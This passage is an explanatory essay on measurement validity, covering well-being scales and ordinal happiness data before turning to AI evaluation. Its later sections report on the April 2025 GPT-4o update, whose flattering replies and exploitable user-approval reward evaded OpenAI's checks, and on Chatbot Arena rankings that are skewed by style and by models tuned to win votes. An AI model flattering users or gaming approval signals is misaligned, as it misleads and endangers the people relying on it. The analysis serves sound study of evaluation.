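The philosopher Nancy Cartwright sees a further difficulty in measuring concepts such as poverty and well-being, which she calls **Ballung concepts**. She takes the term from the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, and "Ballung" is German for a cluster. The cases that fall under such a concept resemble one another in various ways but have no single feature in common. One person may be doing well because she is healthy and cheerful, another because he is finishing a difficult book that he cares about. A researcher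 can make the concept precise by choosing one part of its meaning, but this leaves out other things that people meant by the word. Cartwright and the psychologist Norman Bradburn therefore think that a table of several indicators can represent a Ballung concept better than one number.

### Who chooses the definition

The philosopher Ernest Nagel hoped to keep such choices out of science. On his approach, a researcher would report only conditional claims, such as "if well-being is life satisfaction, then long commutes reduce it", and leave others to judge whether well-being is life satisfaction.

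Alexandrova objects that somebody still has to decide which conditional claims to investigate. Members of the community being studied disagree about what well-being is, so researchers cannot simply adopt the community's definition. There are also too many definitions to try them all, including some that define well-being as knowledge of God or a meditative state. Leaving the choice to philosophers or voters would not be enough, because value judgements recur throughout a study. For example, someone measuring children's well-being has to decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. Alexandrova adds that scientists learn about values from facts. Developmental psychologists value a child's attachment to carers partly because they have seen what happens to orphans in institutions.

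Her reply shows that Nagel's method cannot remove value judgements, but his conditional wording is still useful because readers can see from it which definition a result depends on. Alexandrova's first rule, that researchers state the values behind their measures, has a similar purpose. It guards against inattention, where researchers make a value judgement without noticing. She quotes a UK Treasury economist who insisted that cost-benefit analysis is "what evaluation means".

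Her next rule is to check whether a finding holds on all the main conceptions of well-being. If it does, the disagreement about values doesn't matter for that finding. If it doesn't, the people concerned should help choose the measure, because scientists who choose alone risk imposing a definition that the people they study have good reason to reject.

Her example is a consultation between 2010 and 2012, in which the Office for National Statistics published possible measures of national well-being and asked whether they gave a complete picture and struck the right balance between objective and subjective. The final set included life satisfaction and a sense of meaning as well as life expectancy and educational achievement. This is close to the table that Cartwright and Bradburn recommend, but it leaves part of the ethical choice open. If life satisfaction rises while life expectancy falls,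 somebody still has to decide whether the country is doing better.

The consultation also relied on people who chose to respond. Alexandrova would prefer to bring scholars, researchers and policymakers together with a representative sample of the people a measure will affect, and have them discuss the options before deciding. She concedes that this would be expensive and might not work.

### What makes a scale valid

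A questionnaire may fail to capture a concept even after everyone agrees on its definition. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a way to check. They placed a construct such as life satisfaction in a **nomological network**, a set of lawlike relations with other things. A theory of life satisfaction might predict that satisfied people will seem content to their friends and that unemployment will lower people's scores. A successful prediction supports both the theory and the scale, while a failed one counts against the two together without showing which is wrong. Duhem made a similar point about experiments in physics.

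*Is Construct Validation Valid?* (Alexandrova and Haybron, 2016) describes how Diener's team tested the Satisfaction With Life Scale. The team used factor analysis, which looks for a small number of dimensions underlying people's answers, and found that one dimension accounted for 66% of the variance. As the team expected, scores also correlated more strongly with other judgements of life than with measures of emotion or self-esteem.

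In another test, the team compared the scores of 53 elderly people in Illinois with ratings from long interviews and found a correlation of 0.43. That is adequate by the standards of the field, but the ratings account for less than a fifth of the variation in scores (0.43² ≈ 0.18). The interviews were about how active people had remained and how far they directed their own learning. The interviewers might therefore have given a low rating to someone enjoying an idle retirement because they had a different idea of a good old age, even if the questionnaire had measured that person's well-being correctly.

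Alexandrova and Haybron think the method is sound in theory. They compare it with Chang's account of temperature, in which scientists refine a concept and its measures together. But they object that psychologists check correlations thoroughly while neglecting the concept. Almost everything people value correlates with almost everything else, so two scales can both show plausible correlations even when they differ on what matters most.

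Some researchers preferred questions about life as a whole to questions about emotions because the answers correlated more strongly with income, freedom and good government. In a large study from 2010, however, answers about emotions correlated more strongly with other things, such as whether people had been treated with respect and had friends to count on. Researchers cannot determine from the statistics alone which pattern a measure of well-being ought to have.

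The same neglect can affect the content of a questionnaire. The 20 words in PANAS, a popular scale of positive and negative mood, came from a long list of English mood words that was shortened using factor analysis. The final list includes "attentive" and "alert" but nothing about joy, sadness or peace of mind. Alexandrova and Haybron therefore want a further test, normative validity, which requires a measure to respect whatever makes its construct important. They acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this, and that their examples don't show how common the problem is.

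Alexandrova makes a stronger criticism in The Brains Blog's *Is Well-being a Number?*, where she writes that researchers mostly test well-being questionnaires against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour. Andrew Maul, a specialist in psychological measurement, found experimental support for this concern in 2017. When he gave people questionnaires about psychological properties that don't exist, common checks would have classed the questionnaires as valid. Passing those checks is therefore weak evidence that a scale measures anything, though this doesn't mean that life satisfaction is imaginary.

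Samuel Messick argued in 1989 that validation should also examine the consequences of using a score. Suppose a government gives extra money to the districts that report the lowest life satisfaction. People who have long been poor may report being fairly satisfied because they have lowered their expectations, so their districts may miss out on the money. For Messick, this would count against the validity of using the scores for this purpose, because the harm arises from something the scale leaves out. If ministers used an accurate scale to punish unhappy districts, the fault would lie with them rather than with the scale.

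Denny Borsboom and two colleagues proposed a much narrower definition in 2004, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Correlations are then only evidence of validity, and the consequences of a test are a separate matter. This is a clear form of measurement realism, and it explains what was wrong with Maul's questionnaires, since there was no attribute for them to measure.

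Their conditions are hard to apply to well-being. If it is a Ballung concept, there may be no single attribute that causes the scores. Life satisfaction is a better candidate, but some people may form a judgement of their life only when a researcher asks for one. In other cases, the conditions are too easy to meet. Warm weather raises ice-cream sales, so sales figures would count as a valid measure of temperature, even though they are unsuitable for setting an oven. Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *Valid for What?*, questions whether an instrument can be valid regardless of what people want it for. This doubt fits Parker's view that a model should be adequate for a purpose.

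Elina Vessonen (2020), in *Respectful operationalism*, would let researchers define a concept by a test, as Bridgman did, but only after checking that the test reflects what people commonly mean by the concept and that its scores are usable. Jané (2024), a graduate student, gives an example in the blog post *Respectful Operationalism, Realism, and Models of Measurement Error in Psychometrics*. A questionnaire that asked only for people's age could not define depression, because age is not what anyone means by the word.

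Jané also works out what the different views imply about error. On strict operationalism, a person who scores 24 on Monday and 27 on Tuesday has two correct scores. A more relaxed operationalist defines the person's true score, T, as the average score, X, that they would get over all possible sittings:

T = E[X], so E[X − T] = 0

Each sitting can now contain some error, but the errors average to zero by definition. If most people exaggerate their satisfaction to please an interviewer, the exaggeration becomes part of the true score, whereas a realist would call it bias. Under Vessonen's requirement, researchers have a reason to reject a test that differs too much from ordinary meaning, but they still have to decide whose meaning counts, which is again partly an ethical question.

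### Whether the steps are equal

Agreement on what a scale measures would not show that its averages are meaningful. Ratings of satisfaction are ordinal, like ratings of considerateness, so relabelling the answers can reverse the order of two averages. Suppose two people in group A answer 5 on a seven-point scale (a mean of 5), while two people in group B answer 2 and 7 (a mean of 4.5). Changing the top label from 7 to 10 raises B's mean to 6, while A's stays at 5.

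If the other labels stay the same, B overtakes A once the top answer is worth more than 8. The step from 6 to 7 would then be more than twice as large as the others, which is possible but far from obvious. Relabelling cannot reverse some comparisons. If B's answers had been 2 and 4, both would be below A's, and no new set of labels could put B ahead.

Happiness surveys often offer only a few answers, such as "very happy", "pretty happy" and "not too happy", and people who choose the same one may feel quite different. *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang, 2019) shows that, without further assumptions, these answers can rank two groups by average happiness only under strong conditions that real data will hardly ever meet.

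Economists usually assume that happiness in each group follows a bell curve. Even then, the ranking is secure only if the two groups have exactly the same spread. Suppose A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, while B has a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Replacing every value x with eˣ keeps all the individuals in the same order. The mean then becomes e^(μ + σ²/2), where μ is the old mean and σ the old standard deviation:

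- A: e^(1 + 0.5) ≈ 4.5
- B: e^(0.8 + 1.125) ≈ 6.9

B is now ahead because the new scale stretches differences at the top, where B has more people. If the group with the higher mean also had the wider spread, a scale that stretched differences at the bottom could reverse the order. Bond and Lang examined nine prominent topics in happiness research and found plausible transformations that reversed the standard results in all of them.

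Researchers can reply that even though a scale can be relabelled, some sets of labels are more reasonable than others. *A Happy Probability* (2024) proposes asking how close the steps between answers are to equal, rather than whether they are exactly equal. Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* distinguishes the requirement that each extra point stand for the same increase in feeling from the requirement that a given number mean the same to different people and at different times. Comparing people requires both, because a cautious person's 7 may be an enthusiast's 9 even if each uses equal steps.

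A scale can have equal steps only if the attribute it measures is a quantity, meaning that its differences have sizes that can be compared and added. The Australian psychologist Joel Michell argues that psychologists assume attributes are quantities without testing it, though it is an empirical hypothesis. Stevens's loose definition of measurement made this easier to assume. Factor analysis doesn't test the assumption, because it normally treats the answers as quantities from the start.

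Luce and Tukey's work on equal-step scales offers a possible test. For example, health and income both affect life satisfaction. If better health raises satisfaction at one level of income, it should do so at every level. The order of satisfaction across combinations of health and income must also meet further conditions. These conditions are hard to check because people's answers vary for many other reasons.

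Physicists also treated temperature as a number before they could justify doing so, so the psychologists have some defence. But Regnault and his successors later tested their assumptions, and Michell complains that psychologists rarely do. Uher, Arnulf and Hanfstingl (2025) continue the argument in *Critical debates on quantitative psychology and measurement*, a collection that includes a paper suggesting that questionnaire data may reflect language instead of psychology.

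### Reported feelings and later actions

Kaiser and Oswald accept that a happiness score such as "8 out of 10" is made up, in the sense that there is no unit of feeling. They ask whether such scores predict what people do. They are deliberately following the economist Milton Friedman, who held the instrumentalist view that theories should be judged by their predictions.

Kaiser and Oswald used annual surveys of the same people in Germany (1984–2018), the United Kingdom (1996–2020) and Australia (2001–2020), with about 700,000 observations in total. Respondents rated their satisfaction with their home, partner, job or health, usually from 0 to 10 in Germany and Australia and from 1 to 7 in the United Kingdom. The researchers then checked whether respondents had moved house, separated, changed jobs or been to hospital by the following year.

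They compared this one rating's predictions with those from a set of economic and social facts, including income, employment, education, marital status and number of children. The table lists the figure for the rating first and the one for the facts second. Each is an adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in the outcome that the equation accounts for.

| Later event | Germany | United Kingdom | Australia |
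|---|---|---|---|
| Moving house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separating from a partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changing jobs | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Going to hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

The single rating did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, though often by very little. Its advantage was clearest for jobs, where it did better in all three countries. Both sets of equations also allowed for age, survey year and lasting differences between individuals, so these contribute to every figure in the table. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships Is Surprisingly Predictive* reports that people who rated their job satisfaction 6 out of 7 had a 10% probability of quitting.

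Allowing for lasting differences between individuals helps with the problem of comparing people, because someone who always gives low ratings doesn't distort the result. Kaiser and Oswald found that, for all four events, people were more likely to leave when they were less satisfied than usual for them.

These results make it unlikely that people choose their numbers at random. But they don't refute Bond and Lang, because a scale that recorded only order could predict actions just as well. Kaiser and Oswald cite Bond and Lang among the sceptics but don't answer their proof. A more relevant finding is that, in most cases, the probability of leaving fell by roughly the same amount with each extra point of satisfaction, although British couples were an exception.

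A straight line would show that the steps are equal only if the probability of leaving falls evenly as satisfaction rises. Nobody can check that without already having an equal-step measure of satisfaction. De Luc's test with mixtures of water had the same problem. The similar pattern across countries and kinds of decision makes it less likely, but not impossible, that people's answers are badly stretched at one end.

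Kaiser and Oswald also tested satisfaction with particular parts of life, so their figures only indirectly support the question about life as a whole. How much the remaining doubt matters depends on how the answers are used. An employer who wants to know which staff may leave needs only the order of the answers, but a government choosing between raising one person from 2 to 3 and another from 7 to 8 needs the steps to be equal. It must also decide whether the person at 2 should come first anyway.

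## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: good scores and unwelcome behaviour

AI companies also ask people how satisfied they are, though more crudely than psychologists do. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, lets users give an answer a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version scored well before release, and the users who tried it liked it. A few days after the release, OpenAI withdrew it because it flattered people.

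OpenAI gave the dates in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company had concluded that the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

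According to OpenAI, the model not only complimented users but also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that the model told one user that a café selling soggy cereal had potential, though the user had suggested it as a joke. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

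OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that the company had deployed a model whose goals so clearly differed from the ones the company wanted it to have.

### What the checks measured

OpenAI ran four kinds of check before a launch. The results below come from the company's account and from Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

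| Check | What it recorded | Result for this update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of tasks covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly whether the model would help a malicious user do harm, plus its answers on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
| A/B tests | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down, choices between two answers, and patterns of use | Users preferred it and were more likely to come back daily |
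| Expert "vibe checks" | The impressions of staff who spent time talking to the model, with no score | It "felt" slightly off |

To detect sycophancy, an evaluator needs tasks in which a model is likely to flatter and a scoring rule that penalises flattery. Mathematics and coding problems give little occasion for flattery. The personality tests might have given more, but OpenAI concedes that its offline evaluations weren't broad or deep enough, and none of its pre-launch evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations mostly concerned users who want to do harm, rather than users who are themselves at risk, such as the person hearing radio signals.

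The A/B tests had a different defect. They probably measured correctly how much users liked the new version, but people tend to like flattering answers, so an increase in sycophancy could easily look like an improvement.

### A reward for pleasing people

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives a model a prompt, uses several reward signals to rate its answers, and adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

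An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the same ratings put the flattering answer ahead, 0.72 to 0.68.

OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes makes sycophancy worse. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, suspects in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that OpenAI trained a second model to predict users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this second model was too easy to exploit. The ratings were also among the metrics in OpenAI's A/B tests, so OpenAI was partly testing ChatGPT on what it had just trained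 it to obtain, which is a textbook setting for Goodhart's law.

Lambert also quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. This complicates the case for treating users' own ratings as the best evidence, because users know what they needed but are also being flattered. An outsider reading the transcript has less at stake and may notice the flattery sooner.

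### How much a vague warning is worth

OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy either, and that some worried more about changes in tone and style. But a member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had found the new version too eager to prolong conversations and over-the-top in validating users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

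OpenAI launched the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. In a commentary that reuses OpenAI's title, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) thinks the biggest mistake was to trust evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

That is easy to say after a bad launch. Lambert points out that models often feel weird and that it can be very hard to work out why. Testers may have been just as uneasy about updates that turned out well, but nobody publishes accounts of those.

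Suppose 5% of updates are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the bad ones and 30% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 updates:

- 50 are bad, and testers feel uneasy about 40 of them.
- 950 are good, and testers feel uneasy about 285 of them.

If testers report unease, the chance that the update is bad is therefore 40/325, or about 12%. That is more than double the original 5%, but the update is still probably fine. If testers felt uneasy about 60% of good updates, the chance would be under 7%.

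Whether to launch also depends on the cost of each mistake. Let L be the cost of launching a bad update and D the cost of holding back a good one. Ignoring other costs, holding back an update that makes testers uneasy is worthwhile if:

(40/325) × L > (285/325) × D, or L/D > 285/40 ≈ 7

When testers have no complaint, only 10 of the remaining 675 updates are bad, so holding one back makes sense only if a bad launch does at least about 67 times as much harm as a needless delay. The testers' opinion therefore changes the decision only when that ratio is between about 7 and 67. If it is lower, the company should launch despite their unease, and if it is higher, the company should hold back even the updates they have no complaint about until it has better evidence.

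ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, some of them in fragile states of mind, so a bad launch could easily do more than seven times as much harm as a short delay. OpenAI could limit the harm by reversing the update within days, but that wouldn't undo decisions people had made on the model's advice. OpenAI had released only five major GPT-4o updates in about a year, and at the rates in the example, testers would object to one or two of them. On these assumptions, heeding the testers was the better policy even though they would be wrong seven times out of eight.

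A more specific warning would be stronger evidence of a bad update. If 5% of updates are bad, and testers complain of flattery in 60% of the bad ones and only 5% of the good ones, then a complaint of flattery means a 39% chance that the update is bad. It therefore matters whether the team had named sycophancy as a concern before the launch.

The good A/B results were also weaker evidence than they seemed. If flattering updates please users as often as good updates do, a good result leaves the 12% unchanged, and if they please users more often, a good result makes it more likely that the update is flattering.

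OpenAI described its choice as one between launching and withholding the update, but it could also have delayed the launch to test for sycophancy. Suppose such a test catches 90% of bad updates and wrongly flags 10% of good ones, regardless of what the testers thought of them. For any one of the 325 updates that made testers uneasy, failing the test would raise the chance that the update was bad from 12% to 56%, and passing would lower it to about 1.5%.

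### What OpenAI promised

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and poor personality as possible reasons to block a launch. It would act on proxy measurements or qualitative signals of these problems, even when A/B test results were good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process.

OpenAI's new evaluations are better documented than its willingness to block a launch over testers' concerns. It published sycophancy scores with its next default model, GPT-5, in August 2025. In October, its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced an evaluation of emotional reliance, which OpenAI's researchers had been studying in April but its launch checks had not covered. Neither step shows that testers' concerns alone, without a bad score, have stopped a launch. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that OpenAI had published no technical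 details of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer new model wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. That goal still gave staff a commercial reason to value the same kind of measure on which the April update had scored well, though it doesn't mean OpenAI broke its promise.

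### Whether people prefer flattery

A team led by Myra Cheng at Stanford published a fuller version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science* in March 2026. In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, the team tested how sycophantic answers affect people and whether people like those answers.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined being a person whom users of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong in a conflict. They read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

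The table gives the estimated effect of the sycophantic replies compared with the others, in points on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends | Rated quality of the reply | Likelihood of returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like style (804 people) | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.64 | +0.83 |
| Imagined conflict, reply presented as human or AI (801 people) | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.90 | +0.96 |
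| Own conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.46 | +0.61 |

Participants preferred the replies that made them less willing to repair a relationship. The ratings are ordinal, but the researchers reached substantively the same conclusions about judgements and intentions when they repeated the analysis without assuming equal steps between ratings. In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of participants who had read non-sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

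OpenAI might still have rewarded flattery if it had asked users directly about honesty. Participants rated the sycophantic model 6 to 9% higher on moral trust, a score that combines items such as "is truthful" and "is considerate". They also called it objective or fair about as often as they did the other model.

No group in the experiments received a balanced answer, so the results don't show that people prefer flattery to balance. The live-chat model either defended participants or condemned them, and many people would prefer to be defended. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral group, and say that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval.

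The results also seem to conflict with the public reaction in April, when ChatGPT's most vocal users hated the update. This may be partly because the participants had only one conversation, whereas someone who uses ChatGPT every day sees the same praise for every idea. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The people who complained online may also have differed from the average user in the A/B test.

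### Unmeasured or unmeasurable

Sycophancy was measurable before April 2025. Anthropic had developed an evaluation for it in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions. OpenAI published its own scores about three months after the rollback. So the incident is mainly evidence against the metrics OpenAI was using, and little evidence that numbers cannot capture sycophancy.

An existing test might still have missed the problem. Adler asks in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now* what OpenAI's tests would have shown if it had run them. Many earlier tests checked whether a model agrees with a false statement, such as that Nice is the capital of France. Cheng and colleagues studied **social sycophancy**, in which a model affirms the user's actions, views or self-image. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them, it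 contradicts the user while flattering them, so a test of agreement would miss the flattery.

Their own metric is the action endorsement rate:

endorsement rate = answers that explicitly affirm the action / (answers that explicitly affirm it + answers that explicitly don't)

The researchers found that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average. The human figure for these posts is 0% because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. The version of GPT-4o they tested dated from November 2024, so the April update worsened a problem that already existed across the industry.

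The metric leaves out answers that are neutral or only imply approval, because human checkers couldn't classify those reliably. On the general advice questions, the typical model's rate is based on 885 of 3,027 answers. The researchers got similar results when they counted the excluded answers in different ways. Still, the measure is most reliable for open approval, so it may miss subtler flattery.

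GPT-5's scores raise the same concern. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the model's release, quotes OpenAI's results on a fixed set of messages meant to provoke sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests with real traffic, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* calls this kind of progress significant. The commentary accepts that reducing blatant flattery is a large improvement, but warns that training against the behaviour people notice may teach models to flatter them without their noticing.

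Deciding how much agreement is too much is a deeper difficulty. Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the study's methods in a July 2026 letter to Science and, as quoted by Simanaitis (2026), called sycophancy "a predictable by-product" of training on users' preferences. Cheng's team replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that the right human baseline depends on the AI's role. People expect different amounts of agreement from an adviser, an editor and an assistant, and often use one chatbot as all three, so any single baseline is imperfect. A sycophancy score can be adequate for one role and misleading for another.

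GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Experts who compared the two models judged GPT-5 safer, but some users protested that it was colder and that they felt as if they had lost a friend, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. These complaints show that what a safety team counts as an improvement can be a real loss to the person using the product, though they don't show how many people agreed or whether GPT-4o had been good for those who missed it.

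Some of that loss may be avoidable, because a chatbot can be warm without approving of what the user did. It could, for example, kindly tell someone that they owe their sister an apology. In the first of the Stanford experiments, making replies warmer had no significant effect on whether participants thought they were in the right or wanted to make amends. But training a model to be warm also tends to make it more sycophantic, so a developer would have to measure both warmth and sycophancy.

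By the end of November 2025 OpenAI was letting customers set the tone themselves by choosing among personalities such as "candid" and "friendly". This does less for the sister, who has no say in which personality advises the person she is quarrelling with.

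## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by users' votes

Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website, compare AI models without knowing which ones they are, unlike the people whose thumbs-up ratings OpenAI used to train GPT-4o, who knew which product they were rating. A visitor types in any question or request, and two models answer side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes by pressing one of four buttons. Two of them pick a winner, the third declares a tie and the fourth, "both are bad", rejects both answers. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Researchers, most of them at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023 and have since turned it into a company, first named LMArena and now Arena.

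Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they chose comparisons over ratings because it is hard to get so many different people to apply one grading standard. Using comparisons also means that nobody has to define a good answer. One visitor may vote for the code that runs and another for the funnier wedding speech, and both votes count towards the same score. The quality being measured is whatever each voter had in mind, so it is hard to say what the score is supposed to be a valid measure of.

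### From votes to a score

Simply counting wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sport. It gives every AI model one score, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Software then finds the set of scores that makes the votes people actually cast most probable. The 400 is a convention from chess ratings and only fixes the size of a point. If A is 100 points ahead, the formula gives:

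1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)) = 1 / (1 + 0.562) ≈ 0.64

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, it should win about 64% of the votes between them, leaving ties aside. If B is also 100 points above C, then A is 200 points above C and should win 76% of the votes between them, even if users have never compared the two directly.

If the formula fits, the scores form an interval scale, like degrees Celsius, because a 100-point gap between two models means the same odds of winning a vote anywhere on the scale. But like a single vote, the scores don't show whether any model is good enough.

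The fourth button, "both are bad", does record whether people find the answers good enough, and their standards have risen. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes, cast between May 2023 and August 2024, on pairs of models that had not changed. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It also rose among individual voters, whom the researchers tracked by network address. In 2024, when most of the voting took place, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner stayed flat.

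People who complained in those months that one of these models was getting worse were probably wrong, and the ranking was probably right. The researchers allowed for the language and difficulty of the requests, though they had no access to the requests themselves. They estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would score about 78% against one from May 2023. Although the models had improved a great deal, voters were about as dissatisfied as before. Across the whole site, they rejected both answers 19.4% of the time at the start and 20.6% at the end.

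### What one ranking hides

Suppose 70% of voters choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and the other 30% choose it only 10% of the time. If everyone votes equally often, A's share of the votes is:

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.42 + 0.03 = 0.45

A ends up about 35 points below B, although most voters favour A. A would lead by about 70 points in a ranking based on the first group alone and trail by about 380 in one based on the second. The combined ranking implies that A is slightly worse than B, which nobody in the example believes.

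The 45% figure correctly predicts how a randomly chosen visitor will vote, but someone choosing a model for herself needs to know which group she resembles. The ranking can also change while the models stay the same. If the second group shrinks to 20% of voters, A's share rises to 50%.

The languages Arena's voters use have changed over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the site, reports that Russian requests grew from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model with good Russian could have risen in the rankings because of that change alone. Voters also ask about some subjects more than others. In one published sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about Star Trek and none mentioned Chaucer.

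Arena publishes separate rankings for some languages and kinds of request, which helps a buyer whose needs match one of them. But it can only split votes by what the site records, which includes that a request was in Russian, for example, but not whether the person wanted comfort or a plan. The conversations are also short, averaging 1.3 turns in early 2024 compared with ten in the SENSE-7 study of empathy, so votes would rarely reward a chatbot for remembering what the user said an hour ago.

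Singh and colleagues also showed that removing a model from the site can change the rankings. They simulated 2,000 votes among four models while the requests gradually shifted from one type of task to another. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and only 20% on the second. Removing D halfway changed the final ranking of the four models, because D's old results still counted and it could not add new ones. They also found that 205 of Arena's 243 public models had more or less stopped appearing in votes, while the operators officially listed 47 as retired.

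### What votes reward

Voters see a longer answer, or one with headings and bold type, before they have checked whether it is correct. In August 2024 the site's operators, then a research organisation named LMSYS, tried to measure how much this matters. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes the method, "style control", which in effect gives each feature of style a score of its own:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style of A − style of B)

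Here γ is the weight that voters give to the feature. For length, the difference is (length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B). LMSYS then rescales it to make the features comparable. Twenty extra words therefore matter much more in a reply of 40 words than in one of 520.

Length had the largest weight, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold type. One unit of difference in length turns an even contest into about 56 to 44. The correction moved some models a long way in the ranking, and the table gives each model's overall rank before and after it.

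| Model | Original rank | Length corrected | Formatting corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Claude 3 Opus ranks 8th, 10th or 14th depending on which features the analyst counts as style. LMSYS concedes that what counts as style is partly a matter of interpretation. A numbered list may be decoration, or it may make a recipe easier to follow. Length can also be a sign of quality, for instance when a model sets out its reasoning. LMSYS analysed existing votes and did not vary the style of answers itself, so it cannot tell how much of the effect of length is due to better content.

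Unlike the original, the corrected ranking estimates which model people would prefer if the answers looked alike. That is useful to someone who suspects that appearance misleads voters, but people who use the product get the appearance too. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended the correction to emojis and to how positive an answer sounds. Deciding that cheerfulness isn't part of an answer's quality is a value judgement, much like deciding to define well-being as satisfaction.

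Developers can also tune a model to what voters like. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that in April 2025 a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick came second on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had released a different version to the public. The site's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the ranked version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's launch announcement, which Willison also quotes, had attributed the score of 1417 to "an experimental chat version".

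The operators published more than 2,000 of the model's contests. According to The Decoder (2025), its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. This fits the style analysis, though it doesn't prove that these features won the votes. The score may well have been accurate, in that voters liked the experimental version, but it misled people because they took it as a score for the model they could download.

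### Private tests and published scores

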